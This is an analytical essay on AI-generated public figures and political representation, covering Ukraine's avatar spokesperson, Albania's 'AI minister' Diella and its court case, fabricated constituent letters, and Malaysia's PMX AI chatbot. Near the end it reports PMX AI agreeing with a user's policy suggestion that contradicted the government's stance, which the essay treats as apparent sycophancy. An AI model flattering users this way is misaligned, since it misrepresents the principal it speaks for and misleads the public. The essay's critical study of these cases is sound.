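# Synthetic Public Figures and Political Representation

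## What synthetic public figures are and what political representation requires

A synthetic public figure is an AI-generated or AI-operated figure that speaks or acts in public life, whether or not a real person is behind it. Examples range from a government spokesperson with a computer-rendered face to an invented citizen whose letters come from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments and campaigns announce some of these figures in press releases, while others are useful to their makers only as long as nobody knows they are artificial.

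In May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry announced a synthetic public figure named Victoria Shi, a computer-generated woman who delivers its statements on consular matters. The ministry's press service told AFP that the statements would be "written and verified by real people" and that AI helped only with the visual part, according to VOA's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson*. Ukrainians who object to something Shi says know they can complain to the foreign ministry.

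A letter to a legislator can hide both who sent it and the fact that a machine wrote it. In 2020, researchers trained GPT-3, then a state-of-the-art language model, on advocacy letters and sent its output to American state legislators as constituents' mail, alongside letters written by people. The researchers reported for Brookings that legislators found the machine-written letters almost as credible, and that response rates for the two sets were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. The researchers wanted to measure how vulnerable legislators were to this kind of deception. A lobbyist trying to defeat a bill could send the same letters, and the legislator would have no institution to call to check who was behind them.

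Shi and the invented letter-writer are equally artificial, but they differ in whether a real person authorised the words, answers for them and can lose their job over them.

### Sorting the figures

The number of openly political AI figures is growing. *Synthetic Politics*, by Guglielmo, Staunæs and Malý, lists 56 cases from 2000 to 2025, nearly four-fifths of them from 2022 or later. Art projects and public-service assistants dominated the early years, followed by campaign avatars, executive spokespersons and digitally resurrected leaders. The paper sorts cases by role, from bureaucratic helper to representative, and by persona, from "thin" (a generic assistant) to "thick" (a named figure with a biography, a voice and a body). This scheme describes well how developed a figure's persona is, but it does not distinguish copies that politicians agreed to from copies made without their consent.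 Its categories cover figures in recognisable political roles, so the total of 56 does not indicate how many invented citizens are writing letters.

To judge whether anyone answers for a synthetic public figure, it helps to know whether a real person is behind it, whether its makers disclose that it is artificial, and whether it only speaks or also makes decisions. Two British cases show the range among disclosed figures. *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Labour MP Mark Sewards has an authorised copy, an AI version of a politician made with that politician's consent, which answers constituents' questions at any hour. According to The Conversation, AI Steve campaigned in the 2024 general election as the avatar of the businessman Steve Endacott, who would himself have sat in Parliament if it had won.

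| Type of figure | Real person behind it? | Artificial nature disclosed? | Speaks or decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official avatar (Victoria Shi) | No single person; a government office stands behind it | Yes | Speaks |
| Authorised copy (Sewards's bot) | Yes, a politician who consented | Normally | Speaks |
| Forged likeness, or deepfake | Yes, someone who did not consent | No | Speaks |
| AI candidate (AI Steve) | Varies; Endacott in this case | Yes | Speaks; might shape decisions if elected |
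| Fabricated persona (an invented constituent) | No; a hidden sponsor stands behind it | No | Speaks |

Most synthetic public figures do not make decisions, but the title held by Diella, Albania's AI minister, implies the power to do so. AI candidates raise the separate question of whether a machine can represent anyone.

Real cases do not fit the rows neatly. Shi has the looks and voice of the singer Rosalie Nombre, who served as her prototype without pay. The ministry says that the two are different persons and that only the digital one comments on its behalf, according to Ukrinform's *MFA Ukraine presents “digital spokesperson” for consular affairs*. Nombre lent her likeness, and nobody should hold her responsible for a consular ruling. The principal matters here, meaning the person or office for whom the figure speaks.

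Messages sent under stolen names are another awkward case. In February 2025 Idaho lawmakers received emails against the grocery tax that bore the names and addresses of real constituents, many of whom said they had never sent them. The lawmakers told Finney (2025) that the emails came from a political action committee. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) reported that, a year later, opponents of a tax on millionaires appeared to flood the Washington state legislature's comment portal under names that included dozens of leaders of unions backing the tax. Whether a person or an AI wrote them, such messages resemble a forged likeness because they attribute to a real person something she did not say. She can find out and object, which cannot happen when the constituent is invented.

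Disclosure can also be partial. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, journalists had two avatars, La Chama and El Pana, read out their reports so that the state could not identify the reporters. The audience can see that the presenter is an AI but does not learn who is behind it. Hiding the principal usually makes a synthetic figure suspect, but here it may keep a journalist out of prison. Malý and Staunæs, in *Synthetic dissidents*, call this a "protective interface", though they concede that a regime could use fake opposition avatars of its own.

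### How such a figure is built

A full synthetic figure has a source of words, a voice, a face, and an office or account that gives it standing. The words come from a human script or from a language model that answers questions as they arrive. Speech software reads the words in an invented voice or a clone of a real person's voice, and rendering software moves the face to match. Kateryna Danshyna reported for the Ukrainian site ITC.ua that Shi's makers filmed a real person from different angles while she read a text. The copy of Sewards pairs a cartoon version of his photograph with his real voice. Neural Voice, the company Endacott was running when AI Steve campaigned, made the copy.

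An invented constituent needs only a name, an address in the right district and an email account, because the legislator never expects to see a face.

A synthetic figure has to get its standing from elsewhere, and Shi's words are official because the foreign ministry publishes them. Each of her videos carries a QR code linking to the same text on the ministry's site, and the ministry disowns any video without one.

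A human can refuse at any of these steps, but some refusals are more useful than others. With a script, an official can strike out a sentence before anyone hears it. A politician who uses a live language model can't do that, but can approve the system in advance (its instructions, the documents it draws on, the subjects it must avoid) and read the transcripts afterwards. When The Washington Post (2025) tried Sewards's copy, it would not comment on Donald Trump or Keir Starmer but discussed Leeds United, which suggests that somebody had set a limit beforehand. Setting such limits is about as much prior approval as a politician can give to live answers.

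In campaign texting, too, a person almost always writes and sends the opening message, and AI takes over when the recipient replies, according to a campaign-technology specialist in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Voters therefore usually read human-approved text only until that point. One vendor promises a reply within 30 seconds, in any language.

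A person can refuse to let the makers of a synthetic figure use their face or voice, but forgers won't ask for permission. Whoever controls the office or account can withdraw the figure. For example, a ministry can retire its avatar, and a platform can close a fake citizen's account if it notices the account is fake.

Sign-off can also be a formality. In *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, Rymon (2025) draws on work by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who describe people rubber-stamping a machine's output because they defer to it, and eventually losing the skill to check it. An official who clears two hundred machine-drafted statements in a morning may have approved them only on paper.

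### Pitkin and Saward on representation

Whether any of this harms politics depends on what representatives are supposed to do. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing, most simply, as to "make present again". Pitkin distinguished several views of what this involves, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. The formalistic view concerns how a representative obtains her institutional position (authorisation) and how the represented can punish her or make her answer to them (accountability). On the descriptive view, a representative should resemble the people she represents. The symbolic view concerns what she means to them, judged by whether they accept her. The substantive view concerns what she does, and Pitkin defines representation in this sense as "acting in the interest of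 the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

Resemblance and acceptance are weak checks on a synthetic representative because a design team can create both more easily than it can create position or conduct. The team can give an avatar any age, accent or skin colour. Shi has Nombre's face but none of her history. Nombre was born in Donetsk, which is now under Russian control, and talks publicly about stereotypes of mixed-race Ukrainians. A team can also revise an avatar's face and manner until audiences warm to them.

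Pitkin adds in *Political Representation* (*Raisons politiques*) that representation belongs to the political system and is not a trait of one individual. That seems right for avatars. Shi represents nobody by herself, and we need to examine the chain from her through the ministry to people whom Ukrainians can vote out.

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objected that Pitkin focused on the representative and took the represented for granted. He treats representation as a claim that an audience may accept or reject. The maker of the claim presents a subject to the audience as standing for an object. The object is a picture of some group or thing, and the referent is the group or thing itself. The maker and subject may be the same person, as when an MP says she speaks for her district. They may also differ, and Saward counts spin doctors among the makers.

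The fake letter fits this scheme closely. A hidden sponsor (maker) puts forward an invented voter (subject) as the voice of local opinion (object) in a real district (referent) to one legislator (audience). Saward's safeguard against false claims is that people can "read back" a claim and dispute how it portrays them. But the district's residents cannot dispute a letter they never see, and the legislator does not know there is a hidden sponsor to challenge.

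Such a claim can work without any authorisation. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an audience makes someone a group's informal representative by treating that person as one, for instance as a credible source on what the group wants. A legislator who takes fifty letters as evidence of what the district wants makes their senders informal representatives of the district. In *A Better Democracy or No Democracy?*, Nasi (2026) found that promoters of AI candidates and ministers promise both privileged access to the people's will and technically optimal solutions.

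A problem with Saward's approach is that if politicians shape what voters want, voters' wants cannot serve as an independent standard for judging politicians. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen (2019) responds by separating acting for people from portraying them as something, so that a group can exist before anyone speaks for it and still change through being represented. Under this distinction, an invented constituent falsely portrays a district, while a forged likeness of its MP pretends to act for it.

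### Four tests

This literature provides four tests for any synthetic figure. Authorisation and accountability come from Pitkin's formalistic view of representation, responsiveness comes from her substantive view, and attribution comes from Saward's distinction between the maker and the subject of a representative claim.

Authorisation is the act, such as an election or a lawful appointment, that gives someone the right to act for others. An authorised copy needs two such acts, because voters must choose the politician and the politician must approve the copy. The Post received the reply "My role is to represent the views and policies of Mark Sewards" from Sewards's bot. By that description, the bot acts for the MP, and for his constituents only through him. A private citizen needs no mandate to write to a legislator, so the only test is whether the person named on the letter exists and agreed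 to send it.

Accountability means a duty to explain one's acts to those represented, with the possibility of sanction or removal. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes how elected officials in Athens had to justify their conduct before the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, and how failure could lead to a jury trial and even death or exile. A chatbot will produce an explanation for anything on request, so an explanation alone does little to establish accountability. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge would put less weight on punishment, arguing that sanctions often fail and that voters do better to select people who already share their aims. But under her alternative, representatives still give reasons for what they do, and voters still need to know the identity of the person they select.

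Responsiveness is the degree to which a representative's acts follow the interests and views of the represented. Theorists have long disagreed about which should prevail when the two conflict. A delegate does what constituents ask, while a trustee follows her own judgement of what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this dispute to AI systems that decide or recommend on people's behalf. The responsiveness test does not require settling the dispute, because both kinds of representative need to know what constituents want. Even Edmund Burke, the classic defender of the trustee, thought that constituents' wishes should carry great weight. Invented citizens give representatives a false picture of those wishes. Planning Magazine quotes the worry from the official's side: "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" A conscientious human legislator can therefore fail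 this test because of synthetic figures she had no part in creating.

Attribution is the ability to trace words or acts to the person or office said to be behind them. The other tests depend on it, since nobody can check an unknown speaker's mandate or vote her out. Yet Malý and Staunæs point out that repression also depends on linking speech to a body that the state can punish. The Venezuelan avatars fail the attribution test by design. Failing it is much more serious for someone who holds or seeks public power than for someone trying to report on it.

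An institution is hollowed out when it fails one of these tests but keeps its outward form. This can happen without AI. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe regimes that hold regular multi-party elections while incumbents abuse state resources and deny the opposition adequate media coverage. With AI, a comment portal might still fill up before every hearing, but with comments that no resident wrote, or an MP's office might still answer every question without anyone there learning what people asked. A single forged clip of a minister is fraud, but it becomes hollowing out if the ministry can no longer show which statements are its own.

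### Speechwriters and form letters

Being artificial does not by itself make a public figure fail any of the tests. Politicians were using other people's words long before AI. Speechwriters draft their speeches, press secretaries compose their quotations, and their offices answer many letters with one template. A politician who delivers a speech adopts it, and is generally held responsible for it even if a speechwriter wrote it.

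The form letter is an especially low standard for comparison. Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared constituents' trust in a standard canned reply, a personalised reply written with AI help and a fully AI-generated one, with and without disclosure. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises the results as showing that generative AI can raise trust by making replies more personal and responsive. Greater trust does not make an office more accountable, since an office that sends a warm reply may have learned nothing from the letter, but the same is true of an office that sends a canned one.

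Broome, a 22-year-old congressional press secretary, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she uses the chatbot Claude to find a reporter's email address but does not let AI produce anything in her boss's name, which she called "a bit of a gray area". Writing in her boss's name is a large part of a press secretary's job. If she gets the words wrong, her boss can ask her why and can fire her. An office that gives the drafting to a language model has to find someone else to hold responsible for the words.

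## AI-generated ministers and government spokespeople

Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Albania have each given an AI figure an official role, but only Albania's has a title that implies the power to make decisions. Victoria Shi reads out consular statements for the Ukrainian foreign ministry. Zayed speaks for the International Affairs Office at the UAE Presidential Court, which serves the country's president. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella in September 2025 as a minister in charge of public procurement.

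| | Victoria Shi (Ukraine) | Zayed (UAE) | Diella (Albania) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | Foreign ministry staff | Not disclosed at launch | Not disclosed |
| What power the figure holds | None; it makes announcements | None; it makes announcements and may answer questions | A minister's title, but no public powers of its own |
| Who answers for it | The foreign ministry | The International Affairs Office | The prime minister, by presidential decree |

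### Victoria Shi and Zayed

Ukraine's arrangement is the easiest to judge because officials write and check all of Shi's statements. According to a launch video that Kyiv Post quoted, her job is to pass on verified news about the work of Ukraine's consuls, including how they respond to incidents involving citizens abroad.

The ministry presented Shi as a way to save time and resources in wartime. Dmytro Kuleba, then foreign minister, said that "real diplomats will be able to be more effective" and could concentrate on helping citizens. The saving is probably modest, because people still have to draft and verify each statement, so the avatar mostly spares the ministry the filming. But the ministry gave up little, since it kept control of every word.

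Much less is public about Zayed, which the Emirati office launched in June 2026. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *International Affairs Office at UAE Presidential Court launches Zayed, an AI-powered spokesperson* says Zayed is meant to communicate the office's initiatives and priorities and reach younger audiences. It quotes the head of the office, Mariam bint Mohammed Almheiri, on technology that "strengthens human connection", but it does not identify anyone who writes or approves Zayed's words. TechPlugged's *UAE Presidential Court's International Affairs Office Launches 'Zayed', an AI-Powered Spokesperson* pointed out that the office did not describe the underlying technology either.

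That omission matters because Zayed may do more than read scripts. The state news agency's report, carried by Emirates 24|7 as *UAE launches AI-powered 'Zayed' spokesperson to transform government communication* (2026), promised "real-time, interactive" communication. If a language model answers questions as they arrive, no official can approve each answer beforehand. The same is true of the British MP Mark Sewards's constituency chatbot, but a careless sentence from an office that deals with other governments could do more damage. A foreign journalist who asked Zayed about a border dispute would not know whether the reply was the UAE's position or only the software's output. The office could avoid this by restricting Zayed to approved text on sensitive subjects.

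Both spokespeople pass the attribution test at the institutional level because anyone can tell which office deployed them. Accountability is weaker in Zayed's case because the Presidential Court serves a head of state whom residents do not elect, while voters can replace the government that Shi's ministry belongs to. The same would be true of a human spokesperson in either job.

### From chatbot to cabinet

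Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, was introduced in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal for documents and services. On 11 September 2025, Rama promoted Diella to his new cabinet, which he presented at a meeting of his Socialist Party after a big election win in May. He introduced Diella as the first member of the government "who is not physically present". He also said that it would take all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for state contracts, making them "100-percent corruption-free", Dawn reported.

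The legal documents were worded more cautiously than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree on 12 September and appointed the Council of Ministers (the cabinet) by a second decree on 15 September. Each decree contained a clause making Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* took this to mean that the president had created a virtual ministry headed by Diella. But *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW, noted that Diella was not listed separately among the cabinet members. Diella could hardly have been listed, because Article 100 of the constitution, as DW explains it, requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person.

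Rama relied on the decree a few days later to put Diella before parliament. On 18 September, while presenting his government's programme, he told the Assembly that Diella was part of his responsibilities and could therefore speak only during his speaking time. He then asked the staff to give it the floor, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Rama thus conceded that Diella lacked a minister's right to address parliament, and by his account it was closer to a video played during his speech.

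The script claimed a much grander status for Diella. On the chamber's screens, an avatar in traditional Albanian dress said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". The script also had it say that some people had called it unconstitutional and that "this has hurt me", and cite 36,000 stamped documents that citizens had received through it. Opposition deputies, who disputed the election result, shouted, banged on their desks and walked out.

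It was unclear how the government had made the video or where the text came from, according to Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature*. This was less transparent than the introduction of Shi, whose ministry explained on the first day that people would write her statements. If a human minister told parliament that she embodied the constitution's values as strictly as her colleagues did, she would face questions about it. Deputies could not question a recording, though they could question Rama, who had asked for it to be shown.

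Rama had turned a session on his own record into one about Diella. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, thought this was deliberate. He told DW that the opposition "found itself debating an avatar" instead of the government's programme or its legitimacy.

### What Diella has done in tenders

To take "all decisions" on a tender, a system would have to judge which companies qualify, compare their bids and award the contract. It would also have to give losing bidders reasons they could contest. There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract.

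A month after the announcement, Diella was still giving e-Albania users simple answers, and the government had released no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Shehu reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) that Semanaj had seen no public evidence of a change by the following February. That month Diella won an award for forward-looking government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, out of more than 1,500 submissions. Awards of this kind are weak evidence that a system works as its makers promised, and at the time outside experts still could not establish what Diella did.

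The best official description since then is in a decision published in November 2026, in which Albania's Constitutional Court called Diella a platform for processing data in procurement and tendering. This goes further than Semanaj's description and suggests that the government connects Diella with tenders in some way. But "processing data" could mean anything from sorting uploaded documents to ranking bids. The judges were settling Diella's legal nature and had no reason to measure its effect on corruption. More than a year after Rama's promise, the public record supports a data-processing role at most.

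### Whether software can resist bribery

Unlike Ukraine's argument for Shi, the Albanian government's argument for Diella rests more on honesty than on cost. Rama promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times. Albania ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index at the time. The argument has some merit, because a program does not take bribes and has no family to favour or threaten.

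*Albania's AI Minister dilemma*, a commentary in European Western Balkans by the chief editor of Shota in Tirana, argues that somebody could deliberately bias the system towards favoured companies. The system could also become biased without anyone intending it, by learning from past awards to those companies. The commentary adds that the government could present a rigged result as mathematics, or blame an "algorithmic glitch" if somebody caught it. It recommends independent professional audits of how the system was built and why it prefers one company or price to another. According to the commentary, Albania had no such audits.

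An investigation of the agency that developed Diella makes these objections more concrete. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) also runs Albania's state computer systems. In December 2025, Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime ordered house arrest and other restrictions for senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors suspected irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*, which draws on the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that the officials include AKSHI's director general and her deputy. Investigators suspect that the agency steered contracts worth several million euros to friendly companies, using pressure, threats and illegal tricks to shut out competitors.

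These are allegations, and the reported suspicions do not concern any award made by Diella. They still matter to the argument from incorruptibility, because most of the conduct that prosecutors describe would happen before any software evaluated a bid. If officials frighten a competitor into staying away, a program that works correctly will pick the company they favor from the remaining bids and make the rigged tender look cleaner than it was.

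Monitoring procurement is a more defensible role for AI. Startmag reports that jurists and technology experts who doubted Diella still thought AI useful for analysing data and monitoring administrative procedures. Software could, for example, flag an agency whose tenders keep attracting only one bidder, so that an investigator could find out why. Such software would need some independence from the people it monitored. Rama instead praised Diella for its loyalty and jokingly called it "my daughter", even though it was meant to police contracts awarded by his own government.

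Rama has stood by AKSHI and credits the digitalisation of public services with ending queues at government offices and cutting costs for families and businesses. He may well be right, but these benefits only justify e-Albania, since forms can be put online without an AI minister.

### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

Diella's face and voice are those of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor who has worked on stage and screen for almost 40 years. She was at home with her family, watching Rama present his cabinet, when she learned that Diella had been made a minister. According to her court filing, she had signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, says the contract covered only that use.

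In February 2026, the actor whose likeness was used for Albania's AI minister, Diella, filed a lawsuit in the Administrative Court in Tirana (Tirana Times, *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*, 2026). She is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the company involved in producing the avatar. She wants €1 million in moral damages and asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until its final ruling. The government says the claim "has no basis".

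Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data. Under Albanian law a person's image and voice count as personal data, and he regards any use beyond the agreed purpose or duration as a breach. By Bisha's account of the contract, the government exceeded the agreed purpose in September 2025, when the assistant became a minister, and the agreed duration about three months later. The claim about duration could succeed even if a judge decided that "assistant" was broad enough to include "minister".

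Bisha's complaint also concerns how the avatar's change of role affected her, since it went from an assistant that explains how to get a birth certificate to a minister that speaks for the state. Bisha said that strangers had been addressing her as "Minister Diella" for months and that she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament. Mark Marku, who teaches journalism and communication at the University of Tirana, said, "Together with the image, you do not sell your personality". By contrast, the singer Rosalie Nombre lent her likeness to Victoria Shi, an avatar that the ministry presented as its spokesperson from the start.

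Both cases were still open in mid-2026. Shortly before a constitutional hearing expected on 2 June, Startmag reported that the judges had not yet decided Bisha's claim and that the two AKSHI officials were under house arrest.

A victory for Bisha would not settle who controls Diella, because the government could comply by changing the avatar's face and voice while leaving Diella's title and position in the decrees unchanged.

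### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine deputies of the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, challenged the title itself by asking the Constitutional Court to strike out the clauses on Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law, and sidestepped the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

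The court examined the case on the basis of the documents in May 2026, rejected it by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the October announcement in full. The judges called the question new. They held that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers, or for responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, under which public bodies may do only what the law empowers them to do.

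The court then considered whether it had jurisdiction under Article 131 of the constitution, which lists the kinds of case it can hear. It found that none of the three possible grounds applied.

One route lets the court review normative acts, which lay down general rules. The clauses on Diella did not qualify because they addressed only the prime minister and affected only his legal position. They set no general or abstract rules and did not by themselves create new powers or structures, according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* ("Not an official, but an AI platform", 2026).

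The court can also hear disputes between branches of government over their powers. The deputies claimed that the president had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and the Assembly. The court accepted that such a dispute can exist even if the institutions involved deny it. But whoever brings the case must be part of the dispute or directly harmed by it, and the court found that this group of deputies was neither.

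The remaining route concerns whether constitutional officials, including ministers, are eligible for office and whether they hold other positions incompatible with it, so the court had to decide what Diella is. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the published reasons, which describe the virtual minister as an AI program without physical form. The court reasoned that Diella is not a real person with legal capacity, cannot act independently and has no rights of its own, so the rules on eligibility and incompatibility do not apply to it. The court also held that Diella is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, property of its own or independent legal responsibility for its acts. There was therefore no official whose appointment the court could examine, whatever wording the decrees used.

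Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to Zëri, which cites the Albanian state news agency, they thought the court should have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional. A court can annul only what it has power to review, so they must also have disagreed with the majority about whether at least one of the routes to review was open. Their position has intuitive appeal, because the deputies complained that the president had included a minister in a decree without following the rules for ministers, and the majority answered that those rules did not apply because Diella was not a minister.

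### What the ruling settles and what it leaves open

The decision does prevent a contracting authority from shifting responsibility to Diella. Suppose a construction company loses a road contract and the authority explains that Diella ranked the company's bid second. Under the court's principle, Diella never received the power to award the contract. The authority still holds that power and has to answer for how it used it, so the company knows whom to challenge. Bisha's lawsuit already follows this logic, since all the defendants are people or institutions.

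Even if the company knows whom to challenge, it also needs to find out why it lost. It would have to see the criteria, the data and what the official did with the program's output, but the government had disclosed almost no such information when DW looked in October 2025. If an official approved every ranking without reading it, the program's output would determine the result even though the official held the legal power to decide. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), an Albanian human rights committee and a science and innovation centre, warned in a joint paper that the state's use of AI was growing quickly without a complete legal, ethical and institutional framework to guarantee transparency and responsibility. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj similarly told DW that existing laws on data protection and the civil service do not define how AI may operate or who is legally accountable for what it does.

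The decrees name Rama as the person responsible for Diella, which is a real improvement over an anonymous system, and parliament can in principle remove him. But the Socialists have won four general elections in a row and hold a secure majority, so the deputies who object to Diella do not have the votes to remove him. Responsibility for "the establishment and functioning" of a system is also rather general. Rama can be blamed if Diella breaks down or turns out to have been a publicity exercise, but the wording does not identify which official should explain the award of a particular road contract.

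Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) notes that the decrees remain in force, and the government can go on calling Diella a minister. The finding that Diella is not an official denied it any powers, but it also removed one of the grounds on which a court might have examined the title. In theory, an institution that has been directly harmed could still bring a dispute over powers. According to the deputies, the president invaded the powers of the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and the Assembly. Rama is the prime minister, leads the Council and has a majority in the Assembly, so a complaint from any of them is unlikely.

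The majority's restraint is defensible. A clause with no legal effect beyond the prime minister does little legal harm, and a constitutional court that annulled empty titles would be policing symbolic politics. The reasoning also leaves room for a challenge if the title ever gains legal effect. A law or government decision that gave Diella general authority to award tenders would look much more like a normative act, which the court can review. Judges could then apply the principle that a tool cannot acquire public powers, though they might treat it as less than binding because the court did not need it to dismiss the deputies' case.

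The title "minister" has had political effects even though it has no legal ones. It helped make Diella international news, led strangers to address an actor as a member of the government, and supported a promise about tenders that the public still cannot check. Albania is a partial case of hollowing out. Nobody can question or disqualify the minister, but human officials keep the powers that would normally come with the post. The accountability gap is narrower than the September 2025 announcement implied, and what remains mostly concerns information about how officials use the software.

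### AI systems in cabinets and boardrooms

Other governments have given AI systems formal roles without giving them a human likeness. In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Later in 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the state's stakes in major companies, announced that it had given an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board of directors.

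Whether an AI system advises or votes matters more here than whether it does so in a cabinet or on a company board. Ministers can ignore an AI system's analysis, and they remain responsible for the decision either way. The main risk is that they defer to the analysis by habit, or cite it to avoid defending their own choice. Publishing the advice alongside the decision would make both problems easier to spot.

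If the human directors of a fund split evenly over selling a company, the software's vote would decide the sale. Shareholders or the state can dismiss a director who votes recklessly, and in many legal systems they can also sue for breach of duty. Neither sanction can deter a program, so responsibility would have to fall on the people who configured the system or on the directors who agreed to count its vote. The Albanian court's principle would prohibit giving software such a vote over public powers in Albania, but it has no force in Kazakhstan, and a state-owned fund can argue that its board exercises commercial rather than public powers.

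## AI copies of real politicians, authorised and forged

An authorised copy imitates a particular politician, unlike Diella, which has an actor's face but is not modelled on any politician. People who consult a copy want to know what that politician thinks. If they ask about something the politician has never considered, the software predicts an answer and gives it in the politician's name.

### How an authorised copy works

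The makers of a conversational copy start with a general language model and a record of the politician's speeches, articles and policies. They can train the model further on this record so that the model's output resembles the record. Or they can leave the model as it is and add software that searches the record for passages relevant to each question, for the model to use in its answer.

If a constituent asks about a railway line that the politician discussed in a speech last year, a good copy finds the speech and paraphrases it. If somebody proposed the line only this morning, the record contains no answer, but the model can still write a fluent one by extending patterns in the record and in its wider training data. The constituent cannot easily tell which kind of answer she received. The makers can instruct the model to reply that the politician has not taken a position, though it may not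 always do so when it should.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has used AI to address audiences in several Indian languages, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has appeared in AI-generated multilingual messages, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double* (2026). A politician can approve the text of such a message beforehand, so the main new risk is mistranslation. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, instead used an avatar that answered voters' questions during his election campaign.

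### PMX AI

On 18 July 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched an AI copy of himself on WhatsApp. It is called PMX AI because he is the country's tenth prime minister. His party, Parti Keadilan Rakyat (PKR), started the project, and a Malaysian company, Zetrix AI, built the copy from his writings, his speeches and his government's policy record. Zetrix told The Straits Times that it continuously updates the copy with his latest remarks.

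According to the launch video, "no leader can be everywhere, at every moment." Anwar wanted the copy to collect opinions as well as give them. In a social media post quoted in Caixin's *马来西亚总理安瓦尔发布AI分身 收集民意可办政务* (2026), he asked Malaysians to use it to share their views, concerns and hopes. CNA's *Meet PMX.AI* (2026) reports that Zetrix said the copy would gather "ground sentiment" from voters.

The copy was also supposed to handle government services. Its engineers designed it to carry out multi-step tasks without a person checking each step. For example, it would guide someone through a driving licence renewal, send a payment link and confirm the payment. None of this was ready at the launch. SAYS's *You Can Now Chat With PMX AI On WhatsApp. Here’s His Number* listed licence, passport and identity card renewals among future updates.

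PMX AI went offline after about a day. By then users had posted screenshots of its stranger answers, and *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch* (Wong, 2026) collected several of them. One user had it write computer code. When another limited it to yes or no and asked whether people should vote for Anwar again, it answered no.

The political scientist James Chin asked PMX AI about Sabah, a Malaysian state with a long-running claim to 40% of certain revenue. The copy at first gave the government's position. It acknowledged that the constitution entitles Sabah to payment, and described the federal government's appeal against a High Court ruling as a matter of paying sustainably. Chin then suggested that the government respect the ruling and start paying in instalments. The copy called this "a fair and practical suggestion" that "merits serious consideration".

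The answer about re-election was embarrassing but mostly harmless, since nobody will believe that Anwar wants to lose. The answer about Sabah was more serious because it was plausible, and a reader could take it as a hint that the prime minister would consider instalments while his government was still in court. The copy may simply have been agreeing with the user, as language models tend to do. When Wong tested it on simple questions about current policy, it was fairly accurate and made no factual errors, but problems arose when users pushed it beyond what was on record.

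It is unclear what happened to the opinions PMX AI collected. Wong found no explanation of whether the Prime Minister's Office or any ministry would read a complaint, and the chatbot tended to refer people with concerns to other agencies. It could not confirm whether anyone monitored individual conversations, and directed such questions to Avatar.inc, the platform that ran it. To pass the responsiveness test, a channel for public opinion needs someone who reads the messages and can act on them. Because a party initiated the project, it also matters whether party strategists can see messages that voters thought they were sending to the prime minister.

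The first notices said the service would return on the evening of 20 July. Eight days later, Anwar was still promising improvements and said, "I only just tried it," according to Business Today's *PMX AI Avatar Undergoing Upgrades, Says Anwar* (2026). If he meant this literally, he had released the avatar to the public before trying it himself. SAYS's *PMX AI Temporarily Taken Offline* reported that the developers were refining its safeguards.

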